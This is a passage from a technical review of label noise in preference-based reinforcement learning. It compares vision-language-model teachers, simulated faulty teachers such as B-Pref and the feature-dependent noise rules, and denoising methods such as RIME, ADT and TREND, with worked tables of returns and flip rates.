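| CartPole | 7B | 45.8% | −201.4 | −2,237.5 |
| CartPole | 32B | 7.0% | −158.3 | −21.7 |
| CartPole | 72B | 0.8% | −46.0 | −23.1 |
| Soccer | 7B | 46.3% | 5.2 | 66.7 |
| Soccer | 32B | 35.6% | 301.2 | 361.5 |
| Soccer | 72B | 29.6% | 84.8 | 3.3 |

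The first row is the experiment's best evidence that a model's errors differ from random ones. With uniform noise, 45.8% of the labels were wrong on pairs of every kind, and the agent failed completely. The agent that learned from the 7B model's labels did far better, though just as many were wrong. Presumably more of the correct labels fell on pairs that mattered for balancing the pole.

Agents trained on labels from the two larger models did worse on CartPole than agents trained with uniform noise. Li and colleagues had the resources for only one run with each of these models, so chance may explain the gaps. For the 72B model, label errors are an unlikely cause, since fewer than 1% of labels were wrong. Another possible cause is that Li and colleagues discard pairs that the vision-language model labels as no different, which changes the reward model's training data.

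Li and colleagues say that learning was faster with the 7B model than with the larger ones, and they connect this to work on language models in which stronger models were not always better teachers. However, the final CartPole returns rise with each increase in accuracy.

None of the Soccer agents solved the task. The best return was 362, while a successful agent's return on Meta-World runs into the thousands. Unexpectedly, the lowest return under uniform noise came at the lowest noise rate. Differences between runs were probably large enough to hide any effect of the noise, so the Soccer results can't show whether the models' errors were more or less harmful than random ones. The errors were common, though, and going from 7 to 72 billion parameters removed only about a third of them, compared with nearly all of those on CartPole.

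### Which pairs do the models get wrong?

Li and colleagues attribute the 7B model's success on CartPole to most of its errors falling on similar images. A reward model trained on such labels could still learn that a fallen pole is worse than an upright one. To support this, they show a pair in which one pole leans left and the other leans right at a very similar angle. They don't plot the error rate against the difference in angle, so the claim rests on examples.

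If the 7B model guessed on every near-tie, with a 50% error rate, and labeled every other pair correctly, near-ties would have to make up 92% of the pairs to produce its overall error rate of 45.8%. This could happen if most images in the agent's experience look alike, in which case the agent learned nearly everything from the other 8% of pairs. Alternatively, there may have been fewer near-ties and the model was wrong on more than half of them, perhaps because it consistently misjudged poles leaning one way.

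Their Soccer example shows a different kind of error. The ball is already in the goal in one image, but the model describes it as out of view and prefers the other image, even though the two differ greatly in the one respect that matters for the task. Li and colleagues had imagined a teacher who overlooks a barely visible football, and the model did almost exactly that. They note that the goal sometimes nearly hides the ball. If the model often makes this mistake, the learned reward will be too low for the states that the agent is supposed to reach.

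Li and colleagues conclude that these errors resemble noise on similar clips, but this fits the CartPole example better than the Soccer one. They attribute the errors both to similar observations and to scenes the model cannot interpret. Errors from the second cause can do the agent far more harm.

Some of the Soccer "errors" may also come from the wording of the prompt. It asks which image is better at achieving the goal of moving the ball into the net, but the simulator's reward also counts reaching the ball. Early in training, before the arm has touched the ball, two images can show the ball in the same place with the hand at different distances from it. The reward is higher for the image with the closer hand, but the prompt doesn't mention the hand. This problem is less likely in CartPole, because the prompt asks how upright the pole is and the reward depends on much the same thing.

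In *VARP*, Singh, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) measured how GPT-4o's accuracy varies across pairs of episodes from Soccer, Sweep-Into and a drawer-opening task. They gave the model the final image of each episode and asked which episode was better, taking the simulator's reward as the truth. They sorted the pairs by the difference in reward. When the final images were nearly identical, the model was right 68% of the time.

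Singh and colleagues next drew the robot's path onto each final image, as a line that darkens from the start of the episode to the end. Accuracy on the near-identical pairs rose to 84%, and half of the errors disappeared. The line doesn't change the true reward of either episode, so the margin in true reward can't explain the errors that disappeared. The model made them because the image didn't show how the arm had moved. A pair can look like a near-tie to the teacher and still have a large margin in true reward, for instance if one arm took a direct route and the other wandered before stopping in the same place.

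This is fairly direct evidence that a model's errors are correlated with what the clips show. The shape of the relationship is less certain. The text of *VARP* says that the sketches helped most when the two rewards were similar, but a figure caption says that they helped most as the difference in progress increased. The paper's summary also repeats the 68% and 84% without the restriction to near-identical end states. According to Singh and colleagues, the sketches reduced errors at every level of difference. (GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Qwen2.5-VL from early 2025, so newer models may well have lower error rates.)

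A model can also label pairs by scoring images instead of answering a question. *Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) used LIV, which scores an image by how closely it matches a written description of the task, and preferred the clip with the higher total score. Because the score is a fixed function of the images, LIV will make the same mistake every time it scores the same pair, and will probably make it on similar pairs too. Even on an expert's demonstration of opening a door, the score tracked progress only loosely.

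Agents trained on LIV's labels alone had no meaningful success on five Meta-World tasks. Adding RIME's filter brought no significant improvement, and Ghosh and colleagues argue that the filter amplified the errors, which is why their own method sends uncertain pairs to a person. The full RIME algorithm had done well with the students' labels on Hopper. The tasks and the algorithm around the filter differ, but repeated mistakes in LIV's labels are a plausible reason for the different outcome. Once a reward model has learned those mistakes, it will easily predict the wrong labels, so a filter that removes surprising labels will keep them.

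These studies lack the corresponding evidence for people. Cheng and colleagues report how often the students disagreed with the experts' reward, but not whether the disagreements were mainly on near-ties, fast movements or clips without a flip. They list the gap between real human errors and simulated ones as a limitation, and Li and colleagues leave user studies with non-experts to future work.

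## How are faulty teachers simulated?

Researchers have no correct answers to check human labels against, so the noise rate in those labels is always an estimate. Most researchers therefore study labelling errors with a scripted teacher, using a rule to flip some of its correct labels. They can then repeat the experiment at different noise rates. The results apply to people only if the flipped labels fall on the kinds of pairs that people get wrong.

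### Five teachers from 2021

A standard set of such rules comes from the researchers who built PEBBLE. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, started from a perfect scripted teacher and changed it in five ways, one at a time, to imitate how people respond. When the teacher has to choose between two segments, it uses a Bradley–Terry formula with two extra settings:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\left[r(s^1_t,a^1_t) - r(s^0_t,a^0_t)\right]\right)}.$$

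Here $H$ is the number of steps in a segment and $r$ is the true reward. $\beta$ controls how reliably the teacher picks the segment with the larger sum. At $\beta = 0$ the teacher chooses at random with equal probability, and as $\beta$ grows without limit the probability that it picks the segment with the larger sum approaches 1. If $\gamma$ is below 1, early steps count for less than late ones.

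| Teacher | Rule | Setting | Does the response depend on the pair? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stochastic | Draws the label from the formula | $\beta = 1$, $\gamma = 1$ | Yes, most errors fall on near-ties |
| Myopic | Picks the larger sum after giving late steps more weight | $\beta \to \infty$, $\gamma = 0.9$ | Yes, errors depend on when the reward comes |
| Mistake | Flips the correct label at random | 10% of labels | No, this is uniform noise |
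| Equal | Answers "equally good" if the true margin is below a threshold | Threshold above 0 | Yes, but it never picks the worse segment |
| Skip | Gives no label if both segments earn less than a threshold | Threshold above 0 | Yes, but it never picks the worse segment |

For a fixed $\beta$, the stochastic teacher's error rate depends on the scale of the reward. Suppose one 50-step segment earns more than another at every step, by 1% of the maximum reward per step. In Walker, where that maximum is 1, the total rewards differ by 0.5 and the teacher is wrong 38% of the time. In a Meta-World task with a maximum of 10, they differ by 5 and the teacher is wrong 0.7% of the time.

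The myopic teacher judges mostly the end of a segment. In a 50-step segment with $\gamma = 0.9$, the last 10 steps carry 65% of the total weight. Suppose one Cheetah runs at 6 metres per second for 40 steps and slows to 3 for the last 10, while another runs at 5 throughout. Their true rewards sum to 27 and 25, but the weighted sums are about 4.0 and 5.0, so the teacher prefers the steady runner. It makes the same choice every time it gets this pair, so the flip rate on pairs like this one is 100%, well above the 50% at which a preference reverses.

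Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and an older algorithm with each teacher, using ten runs per condition. Both algorithms did fairly well when all the labels were correct, but often did poorly with the mistake and stochastic teachers. On Quadruped, the equal and skip teachers were more useful than the perfect one, so it may be better not to force a choice on some pairs, even if the teacher would choose correctly. (Lee and colleagues describe the skip teacher here as passing over similar behaviours. By their own definition, it passes over pairs in which both segments are poor.)

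### Were correlated errors new in 2026?

The myopic teacher is a clear case of feature-dependent noise, since its errors depend on how the reward is distributed within the two clips. Li and colleagues cite this earlier teacher and say that they go beyond such simple models, but they also write that, to the best of their knowledge, they are the first to introduce feature-dependent noise in preference-based reinforcement learning.

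The stochastic teacher may be another earlier case of correlated errors, depending on what counts as an error. Li and colleagues define a perfect teacher in two ways, as one that always picks the segment with the larger true reward or as one that picks it with the Bradley–Terry probability. Under the second definition, the labels that make Lee and colleagues' stochastic teacher irrational are the ground truth. Li and colleagues' experiments use the first definition, though, and under it the stochastic teacher does make correlated errors.

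Li and colleagues tie errors to physical features such as torque and to the similarity of whole clips, neither of which appears in the 2021 set of simulated teachers. They also fix the noise rate at 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, so they can compare correlated and uniform noise with the same number of wrong labels. The stochastic teacher's noise rate varies with the pairs it labels.

The older set is still in use. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts all five teachers to a setting where simulated users give a single clip a binary label based on whether its score passes a threshold. Its myopic users give more weight to the end of the clip, as in 2021.

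### Errors on clips that look alike

If two clips are nearly the same, the equal teacher recognises this and answers accordingly. Li and colleagues argue that people without expertise may not reliably notice the similarity and will give inconsistent labels instead. Their similarity noise imitates this by making errors more likely as the distance between two clips shrinks. For segments $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, the example they give is

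$$N(\tau_1, \tau_2) = \min\left(1, \frac{1}{\lVert \tau_1 - \tau_2 \rVert^2}\right),$$

where $N$ is the probability of a flip. (They describe this probability as proportional to the distance, but it falls as the distance grows, as their explanation requires.)

The raw distance treats each segment as a single list of the observation and action values from every step. A 50-step segment has 1,150 values in Cheetah and 4,500 in Quadruped. If each value differs by 0.1 between the two segments, the flip probability is about 9% in Cheetah and 2% in Quadruped. Producing a chosen noise rate in every task therefore takes a step beyond the formula, such as ranking the pairs by distance and flipping the labels of the closest 10%.

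Raw distance compares two clips at matching timesteps. If two Walkers have the same gait but are half a stride apart, their legs are in opposite positions throughout, so the distance is large. A person would probably call these clips very similar.

Li and colleagues also measure distance with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a short list of numbers from which it can roughly rebuild the original. They trained one for each DeepMind Control task on segments from an earlier, ordinary run. It reduces a Cheetah segment to 128 numbers, a Walker segment to 256 and a Quadruped segment to 512, and the distance between these lists replaces the distance between the raw segments. This may place the two out-of-step Walkers close together, but it isn't guaranteed to, because the network is trained to rebuild segments, not to judge similarity as a person would.

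With either distance, the example formula always flips the label once two clips are close enough. A person who can't tell two clips apart would be wrong only half the time, because being wrong every time requires knowing the right answer. If a real teacher guessed on the most similar 20% of pairs and labelled the rest correctly, the noise rate would be 10%. Li and colleagues' simulated teacher would reach that rate by mislabelling all of the most similar 10%, so it is a harsher model of confusion than the one they describe.

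### Errors on clips that differ in torque

Magnitude noise simulates a teacher who is confused by unstable-looking movement. Li and colleagues reason that large variations in joint torque can make a robot look unsteady and hard to judge. They measure torque from the robot's actions in DeepMind Control and use the displacement of the end-effector, the working end of the robot arm, in Meta-World. They average the size of this feature over each segment, then subtract the second segment's average from the first's to get $\Delta$.

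The current version of the paper gives the flip probability as

$$N(\tau_1, \tau_2) = s\bigl(\beta \log(1+|\Delta|)\,\sin(\Delta)\bigr),$$

where $s$ is the logistic function and $\beta$, a different setting from the one in the 2021 formula, is 1. The text below the formula refers to a sign function, which equals 1 for positive differences and −1 for negative ones, so "sin" is probably a misprint. As a sine, the formula would be strange: the flip probability would be 73% at a difference of 2 and drop to 55% at a difference of 3.

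Reading it as a sign function gives a simple result. If the two averages differ by $d$, the flip probability is

$$\frac{1+d}{2+d} \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{1}{2+d},$$

depending on whether the segment with more torque comes first or second. For a difference of 2, these are 75% and 25%. This breaks Li and colleagues' assumption that swapping the segments leaves the flip probability unchanged.

The two probabilities always add up to 1, so if each segment is equally likely to come first, they average exactly 50%, whatever the difference in torque. The Bradley–Terry model ignores order, so a reward model would learn no more from these labels than from random ones. Yet agents trained with RIME, the filtering algorithm, walked well at a nominal noise rate of 10%, so their labels cannot have come from this formula applied to pairs in random order.

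Always showing the segment with less torque first would not solve the problem either. In Walker, the agent controls six numbers between −1 and 1, so the average torque cannot exceed $\sqrt{6}$, about 2.45. The flip probability would therefore never fall below 22%, which rules out a noise rate of 10%. Dropping the sign function would restore the symmetry, but every pair would then have a flip probability of at least 50%.

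Li and colleagues' descriptions suggest a different rule. They say that magnitude noise flips labels on pairs with large differences in torque, and they suggest that some of their results arise because an algorithm can easily learn to recognise such pairs. Ranking pairs by this difference and flipping the labels of the top 10% or 20% would match what they describe and could produce any noise rate. It would also resemble their margin and hybrid rules, which rank pairs explicitly. Their paper links to no code that could confirm this. They built on RIME, but Cheng and colleagues released its code in 2024, before these noise types existed.

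Even the ranking version is an odd model of a confused viewer. If both robots thrash equally, the difference in torque is zero and the teacher makes no errors, although this should be the hardest pair to judge. If one robot thrashes and the other moves smoothly, the teacher gets the pair wrong. A person might well have a bias here, such as always preferring the smoother clip, but they would be right whenever that clip was better, while the simulated teacher would prefer the thrashing robot.

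### Errors that follow the reward model

Margin noise flips labels on the pairs with the smallest learned margin. Li and colleagues rank the pairs by this margin and flip as many as the chosen noise rate requires. An earlier version of the paper calls this uncertainty-aware noise, and describes it as a teacher who makes errors where the student is also performing poorly. (The PEBBLE results printed under the two names are identical, so the new name doesn't reflect new runs.)

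Because the rule uses the learned reward rather than the true one, the pairs it mislabels change during training. At the first labelling session, the reward model has not yet trained on any labels, so a small learned margin is a poor indicator of the true margin, and the errors can fall on easy pairs as well as hard ones. As the learned reward improves, its near-ties increasingly match the true near-ties, and the errors become less damaging. If the early errors stop the learned reward from improving, later errors will keep falling on pairs with large true margins.

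Two algorithms tested with 20% margin noise get different label errors because each has its own reward model. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the noise is "model-relative". This makes it useful for testing how an algorithm copes with wrong labels where it is least certain, but hard to interpret as a model of people, who can't see the learned reward. It also fits poorly with their general definition, in which the flip rate depends on features of the two clips, because the same two clips can have a flip rate of 0 in one session and 1 in the next.

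The effect of margin noise also depends on how the algorithm picks its pairs. Entropy sampling already favours pairs with small learned margins, so margin noise would select from pairs that are all nearly tied in learned reward, and differences in their ranking would mean less than in a random batch.

Adversarial noise also depends on the learned reward, but Li and colleagues designed it to attack RIME, not to imitate a person. RIME treats a label as reliable if it has a low Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reward model's prediction, which roughly means that the model already gave that label a high probability. The adversary has access to the true preferences, so it can search for pairs on which the wrong label would seem reliable. The easiest targets are pairs that the reward model already ranks incorrectly, because the wrong label agrees with the prediction and a filter of this kind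 is more likely to reject the correct one.

The hybrid types combine margin noise with one of the others. For each pair, Li and colleagues calculate

$$\text{score} = \alpha \cdot \text{score}_{\text{feature}} + (1-\alpha) \cdot \text{score}_{\text{margin}},$$

and aim the errors at pairs that score highly on the combination. The feature score can measure similarity, by either distance, or the difference in torque. With $\alpha = 0$ the result is margin noise, and with $\alpha = 1$ it is the feature-based noise. Similarity hybrids use 0.5 throughout, while magnitude hybrids use values from 0.1 to 0.9 that Li and colleagues picked separately for each task and noise rate.

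This sum adds two scores with different units, so the meaning of $\alpha = 0.5$ depends on how they are put on a common scale. Li and colleagues define the margin score as 1 divided by the learned margin, "or equivalently" any transformation that preserves the order. The choice doesn't affect margin noise, which depends only on the order, but it does affect the sum. A learned margin of 0.01 gives a margin score of 100, which would far outweigh a torque difference of 1 or 2.

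### Ten pairs under each rule

The table below lists ten invented Cheetah pairs from one labelling session. The learned margin is negative if the reward model scores the wrong segment higher.

| Pair | True margin | Learned margin | Raw distance | Embedding distance | Torque difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 14 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
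| 4 | 6 | 0.2 | 20 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 9 | −2.0 | 22 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 5 | 2.6 | 18 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 7 | 12 | 4.0 | 25 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 3 | 1.1 | 11 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 2 | −0.7 | 9 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 15 | 5.5 | 28 | 3.8 | 0.4 |

At a noise rate of 20%, each rule flips two labels. For similarity and magnitude noise, we assume that the teacher ranks the pairs and flips the labels of the top two. For the hybrids, we give each pair 10 points for coming first in a ranking, 9 for coming second and so on, and set $\alpha$ to 0.5. Adversarial noise flips the labels of the two pairs where the reward model assigns the highest probability to the wrong label.

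| Noise type | Pairs flipped | Sum of their true margins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | Any two, at random | 10.7 on average |
| Similarity, raw distance | 1 and 2 | 0.5 |
| Similarity, embedding distance | 1 and 3 | 0.9 |
| Magnitude | 6 and 7 | 17 |
| Margin | 2 and 4 | 6.4 |
| Hybrid of raw distance and margin | 2 and 9 | 2.4 |
| Hybrid of embedding distance and margin | 2 and 3 | 1.2 |
| Hybrid of magnitude and margin | 4 and 9 | 8 |
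| Adversarial | 5 and 9 | 11 |

All the rules produce the same noise rate, but the true margins on the flipped pairs range from almost zero to 17. Similarity noise is mild in this batch because clips that match at every step earn nearly the same reward. This may not be true in every task, since two clips of the robot arm in Soccer could match in almost every number and still differ in whether the ball has crossed the line.

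Pair 3 could be the two runners half a stride apart, far from each other in raw distance but close in the embedding. In pair 4, one segment is clearly better, but the reward model has not yet learned what makes it better. A correct label would be unusually informative here, but margin noise replaces it with a wrong one.

Pair 5 is an ideal target for the adversary because the reward model assigns the wrong label a probability of 88%. The wrong label therefore has a low loss, while the correct one would have a high loss. An algorithm that treats a high loss as a sign of error would flag the correct label as wrong.

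Pair 9 ranks third by raw distance, learned margin and torque difference. None of those three rules flips its label alone, but both of the hybrids built from them do. A hybrid can therefore flip labels that neither of its two parts would flip.

The magnitude hybrid flips pairs 2 and 4 when $\alpha$ is 0.1, pairs 4 and 9 when it is 0.5, and pairs 6 and 7 when it is 0.9. If the hybrid uses the original scores instead of points, an $\alpha$ of 0.5 flips pairs 2 and 4 instead, because the margin score outweighs the torque difference.

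The stochastic teacher from 2021, with $\beta = 1$, would make an average of 1.4 errors on these ten pairs, and 87% of the errors would fall on the first three. It would mislabel pair 1 slightly less than half the time, as a person guessing would, whereas both kinds of similarity noise mislabel it every time.

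## How do denoising methods work, and how do they fare against random errors?

Most researchers who build denoising methods test them on uniform noise. The usual method is filtering, which drops or flips labels that look wrong. The correct labels aren't available to check against, so most filters use a label's loss as the sign of an error.

### Why a large loss is suspicious

Cheng and colleagues built RIME on an earlier deep-learning finding that a neural network trained on partly wrong labels learns the general patterns first and memorises the exceptions later. In Cheetah, most labels favour the faster segment, so a reward model soon learns to reward speed. It then assigns a low probability to a label that favours the slower segment, which gives that label a large loss. For the half-trained Cheetah model described earlier, the loss was 0.13 with the correct label and 2.13 with the wrong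 one. Small-loss methods treat labels with small losses as correct and train mainly on those.

The gap in loss between correct and wrong labels doesn't last. Each of RIME's reward networks has more than 70,000 weights, and a Walker run supplies at most 1,000 labels, so the network can eventually memorise the wrong labels too, and their losses become small. A filter works best after the network has learned the general pattern but before it has memorised the exceptions.

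This approach is well suited to uniform noise. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) points out that the mistake teacher, which flips labels on easy and hard pairs alike, produces labels that no reward function can explain. If the faster runner wins 80 of 100 similar comparisons, a reward for speed can't also fit the other 20. The network has to memorise those 20 one by one, which takes longer. The approach may work less well when errors follow a pattern of their own, because the network can learn that pattern early.

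### How RIME sets its threshold

For each label, RIME computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the label and the reward model's prediction. When the label is 0 or 1, this is the cross-entropy loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. Cheng and colleagues derived a lower bound on this loss for wrong labels.

Suppose the loss on every correct label is at most $\rho$. The model then gives each correct answer a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$, which leaves at most $1-e^{-\rho}$ for the wrong answer. A wrong label therefore has a loss of at least

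$$-\ln\left(1-e^{-\rho}\right) = -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2} + O(\rho^2).$$

The right-hand side follows from expanding $1-e^{-\rho}$ as $\rho - \rho^2/2 + \dots$. The $O(\rho^2)$ terms are negligible when $\rho$ is small. When $\rho = 0.1$, the limit is about 2.35, so the model gives every wrong label a probability below about 9.5%.

RIME turns this limit into a threshold with an extra term:

$$\tau = -\ln\rho + \alpha\rho + \beta_t s.$$

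Here $\alpha$ is 0.5, as in the derivation, and $\rho$ is the largest loss among the labels that RIME used in its last update. The last term allows for changes in the agent's behaviour, which produce new kinds of segments that can give even correct labels a large loss. It raises the threshold as $s$, the standard deviation of the losses, increases. The weight $\beta_t$ falls from 3 to 1 during training, which makes the filter stricter.

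RIME trains on labels whose loss is below $\tau$. It flips a label and trains on the flipped version if the loss exceeds $3\ln 10$ (about 6.9), which happens when the model gives the recorded label a probability below 0.1%. RIME leaves out labels between the two limits but keeps them in the data set, so it can use them in a later update.

| Probability the model gives the recorded label | Loss | Action at a threshold of 2.35 | Action at a threshold of 0.97 |
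| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 0.05 | Keep | Keep |
| 50% | 0.69 | Keep | Keep |
| 30% | 1.20 | Keep | Drop |
| 5% | 3.00 | Drop | Drop |
| 0.05% | 7.60 | Flip | Flip |

The stricter threshold is the realistic one late in training. With 30% noise, RIME's threshold settled at 0.972 on Walker and 0.711 on Button-Press, which correspond to probabilities of 38% and 49%. So on Button-Press, RIME ended up dropping nearly every label that contradicted the reward model's prediction.

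The formula suggests why. The derivation defines $\rho$ as the largest loss on correct labels, but RIME doesn't know which labels are correct, so it uses the largest loss on the labels it kept. If that loss is just below the threshold and the spread term is small, the threshold settles where $\tau = -\ln\tau + \tau/2$, at about 0.70, which is almost exactly the loss on a label to which the model assigns a probability of 0.5.

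Near-ties also weaken the bound. For $\rho$ to be 0.1, the learned margin must be at least 2.25 on every correctly labelled pair. If the model scores the two segments of some pair equally, the loss is 0.69 with either label, so $\rho$ is at least 0.69 and the bound on wrong labels is at most 0.69. The theorem therefore guarantees a gap between correct and wrong labels only if no pairs are near-ties in learned reward.

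The threshold's schedule matters more than its final value. On Walker with 30% noise, Cheng and colleagues tried five fixed thresholds between 0.5 and 1.3 and got returns between 98 and 468, compared with 741 for the moving threshold. Four of the five did worse than PEBBLE, which has no filter and scored 431. On Button-Press, all five beat PEBBLE's 22% success rate, but none came close to the moving threshold's 80%.

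### The warm start

The reward model's predictions are of little use for filtering labels before the model has learned anything. RIME therefore uses PEBBLE's exploration phase to train the reward model as well. The model learns to predict the exploration bonus, which RIME first rescales to lie between −1 and 1.

When labelling begins, RIME's warm start keeps the policy, the reward model and the Q-network, which estimates the future reward of each action. PEBBLE keeps only the policy and resets the Q-network. Cheng and colleagues found that performance then drops sharply, because the new Q-network learns from a reward model trained on noisy labels and misdirects the policy. The warm start made the drop smaller and the recovery faster.

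Cheng and colleagues argue that the warm start also helps the filter, though it is less obvious why it would. The exploration bonus measures how unfamiliar a state is and doesn't directly measure how well the agent walks or presses buttons. Perhaps unfamiliarity and task performance are slightly related, since a Walker that moves about reaches more unfamiliar states than one lying on the floor. RIME also sets $\rho$ to infinity at the start, which makes the first threshold infinite, so it doesn't drop any labels until the model has trained on some.

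### RIME under uniform noise

Cheng and colleagues tested RIME on the six tasks that Li and colleagues later used. A scripted teacher flipped labels at five noise rates, the highest of which was 30%, and each condition had ten runs. The label budget grew with the noise. Walker and Cheetah got 500 labels below 20% noise and 1,000 from there on, while Hammer went from 20,000 to 40,000 and then, at 30%, to 80,000. (Li and colleagues' label counts match the largest of these budgets, which Cheng and colleagues give as totals per run. Li and colleagues' ambiguous figures are therefore probably totals too.)

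The table shows results averaged over the five noise rates, with episodic return for the first three tasks and success rate for the others. MRN, another method derived from PEBBLE, also tunes the reward model to improve the Q-network.

| Task | PEBBLE | SURF | RUNE | MRN | RIME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walker | 692 | 211 | 584 | 537 | 838 |
| Cheetah | 605 | 341 | 424 | 539 | 602 |
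| Quadruped | 209 | 126 | 153 | 140 | 416 |
| Button-Press | 50% | 43% | 27% | 43% | 86% |
| Sweep-Into | 19% | 16% | 15% | 15% | 52% |
| Hammer | 26% | 11% | 12% | 6% | 42% |

RIME clearly leads in five tasks and ties with PEBBLE on Cheetah. In every task, PEBBLE beats the three methods designed to need fewer labels. SURF's low return on Walker is consistent with its design, because both of its ways of adding labels pass on errors.

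The growing budgets make noise look less harmful than it is. Cheng and colleagues also ran both algorithms with the smallest budget at three noise rates, five times each.

| Task and labels | RIME, 10% noise | PEBBLE, 10% | RIME, 20% | PEBBLE, 20% | RIME, 30% | PEBBLE, 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walker, 500 | 909 | 749 | 806 | 490 | 493 | 230 |
| Quadruped, 2,000 | 484 | 292 | 400 | 171 | 117 | 125 |
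| Button-Press, 10,000 | 99.9% | 93.1% | 92.2% | 21.6% | 38.8% | 17.8% |
| Hammer, 20,000 | 46.5% | 36.6% | 41.2% | 20.0% | 1.8% | 15.7% |

At 20% noise, RIME does far better than PEBBLE, but at 30% it does no better on Quadruped and worse on Hammer. Hammer results vary so much between runs that the gap there may be chance. Filtering leaves the reward model fewer labels to learn from, and with 30% noise and a small label budget, the model may never become accurate enough to identify which labels to drop.

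Extra labels help RIME much more than PEBBLE. Doubling the number of labels at 30% noise raised RIME from 117 to 301 on Quadruped and from 38.8% to 80.0% on Button-Press. PEBBLE rose from 125 to 165 and from 17.8% to 22.0% on the same tasks. Filtering seems to make the extra labels worthwhile under uniform noise in these two tasks.

RIME stops working well somewhat below 50% noise. On Walker, with 1,000 labels, the return fell from 647 at 35% noise to 498 at 40% and 164 at 45%. Even with 10,000 labels, the return at 45% noise was only 313. In theory, uniform noise below 50% preserves the order of every pair, so enough labels should recover it, but the number needed grows quickly with the noise. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones by 60 in every 100 at 20% noise but by only 20 at 40%, and measuring a difference one third as large takes at least nine times as many labels.

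### Losses that give wrong labels less weight

A researcher can also change the loss so that wrong labels affect training less, without trying to find them. Cross-entropy is sensitive to wrong labels because it has no upper limit. Mean absolute error (MAE), which is $1-p$ for a label with predicted probability $p$, never exceeds 1.

If the model gives a label probability $p$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the learned margin has magnitude $1-p$ with cross-entropy and $p(1-p)$ with MAE. At $p = 0.01$, these are 0.99 and about 0.01. MAE therefore almost ignores labels that strongly contradict the model, much as a filter would. These include correct labels on pairs that the model has badly wrong, which are the most useful ones to learn from.

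The t-CE loss, a compromise between MAE and cross-entropy, keeps only the first few terms of the infinite series for $-\ln p$ in powers of $1-p$. With one term it equals MAE, and with all of them it equals cross-entropy. Cheng and colleagues used four terms, which caps the loss at about 2.08.

Label smoothing changes the target instead. Cheng and colleagues chose a setting that turns a label of 1 into 0.95 and a label of 0 into 0.05, so the network never has to predict a probability of exactly 0 or 1. This has little effect when the labels are already noisy. With 30% uniform noise, 70% of labels on similar pairs favour the better segment. Smoothing lowers the average target from 0.70 to 0.68, which reduces the learned margin from 0.85 to 0.75 and changes no rankings.

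Adaptive denoising training (ADT) is a simpler small-loss filter than RIME. It drops the labels with the largest losses, increasing the share it drops up to a preset cap. Cheng and colleagues added each of these four methods to PEBBLE and ran them five times with 30% noise.

| Method | Walker | Quadruped | Button-Press | Hammer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PEBBLE | 431 | 125 | 22.0% | 8.6% |
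| PEBBLE with label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 27.8% | 4.2% |
| PEBBLE with MAE | 453 | 246 | 71.2% | 17.8% |
| PEBBLE with t-CE | 548 | 234 | 36.0% | 20.2% |
| PEBBLE with ADT | 572 | 295 | 74.1% | 37.6% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80.0% | 58.5% |

Label smoothing did not help, as expected from the arithmetic. The two filters, ADT and RIME, did best overall, but ADT had an advantage because its cap was set to the true noise rate of 30%. Nobody would know that rate with a real teacher, and RIME doesn't need it.

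### How much of RIME's gain comes from the filter?

Cheng and colleagues tested the warm start and the two steps of the filter separately, again with five runs per condition.

| Parts of RIME in use | Walker, 10% noise | Walker, 30% | Button-Press, 10% | Button-Press, 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (PEBBLE) | 749 | 431 | 93.1% | 22.0% |
| Warm start | 821 | 483 | 92.7% | 25.8% |
| Dropping and flipping | 688 | 457 | 97.2% | 64.7% |
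| Warm start and flipping | 886 | 492 | 89.8% | 35.1% |
| Warm start and dropping | 842 | 693 | 96.9% | 51.4% |
| All three | 909 | 741 | 99.9% | 80.0% |

On Walker with 10% noise, the filter without the warm start scored 61 points below PEBBLE. The standard deviations over five runs were 148 and 123, which gives the difference a standard error of about 86, so the filter may have done no harm, but there is no sign that it helped. At 30% noise, the filter alone added 26 points and the warm start alone added 52, while together they added 310. Where labels are scarce, the filter seems to depend on the warm start.

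On Button-Press, which has 10,000 or more labels, the filter accounts for most of the gain. At 30% noise, it tripled PEBBLE's success rate without a warm start. Flipping labels usually helped too, but adding it to the warm start on Button-Press at 10% noise lowered success from 92.7% to 89.8%. That drop is well within the spread, though Cheng and colleagues say that flipping always helped.

RIME's filter scored lower than ADT when neither used a warm start. At 30% noise, ADT scored 572 on Walker and 74.1% on Button-Press, while RIME's filter scored 457 and 64.7%. The samples are small and the spreads are large, so ADT isn't necessarily the better filter. But RIME's more elaborate threshold has no demonstrated advantage over dropping the worst 30%, at least when 30% is known to be the right figure.

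RIME also outperformed PEBBLE in some tasks when there were no errors to filter. With a perfect scripted teacher, it scored 959 on Walker, against 877 for PEBBLE, and succeeded in 56% of Hammer attempts, against 37%. A difference between the two therefore can't be assumed to come from filtering alone.

### Three models that check one another

RIME's reward models screen labels with their own predictions, so wrong labels they have already learned pass the filter and reinforce the mistake. Huang, Levy and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this in *TREND* by having each reward model choose labels for another to train on.

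TREND trains three reward models at once. For each batch of labels, each model selects the 60% with the smallest losses and passes them to the next model, with the third passing its selection to the first. Each model trains only on the labels it receives. The models start from different random weights and train on the data in a different order, so their errors should differ, and a model's own errors shouldn't determine which labels it trains on.

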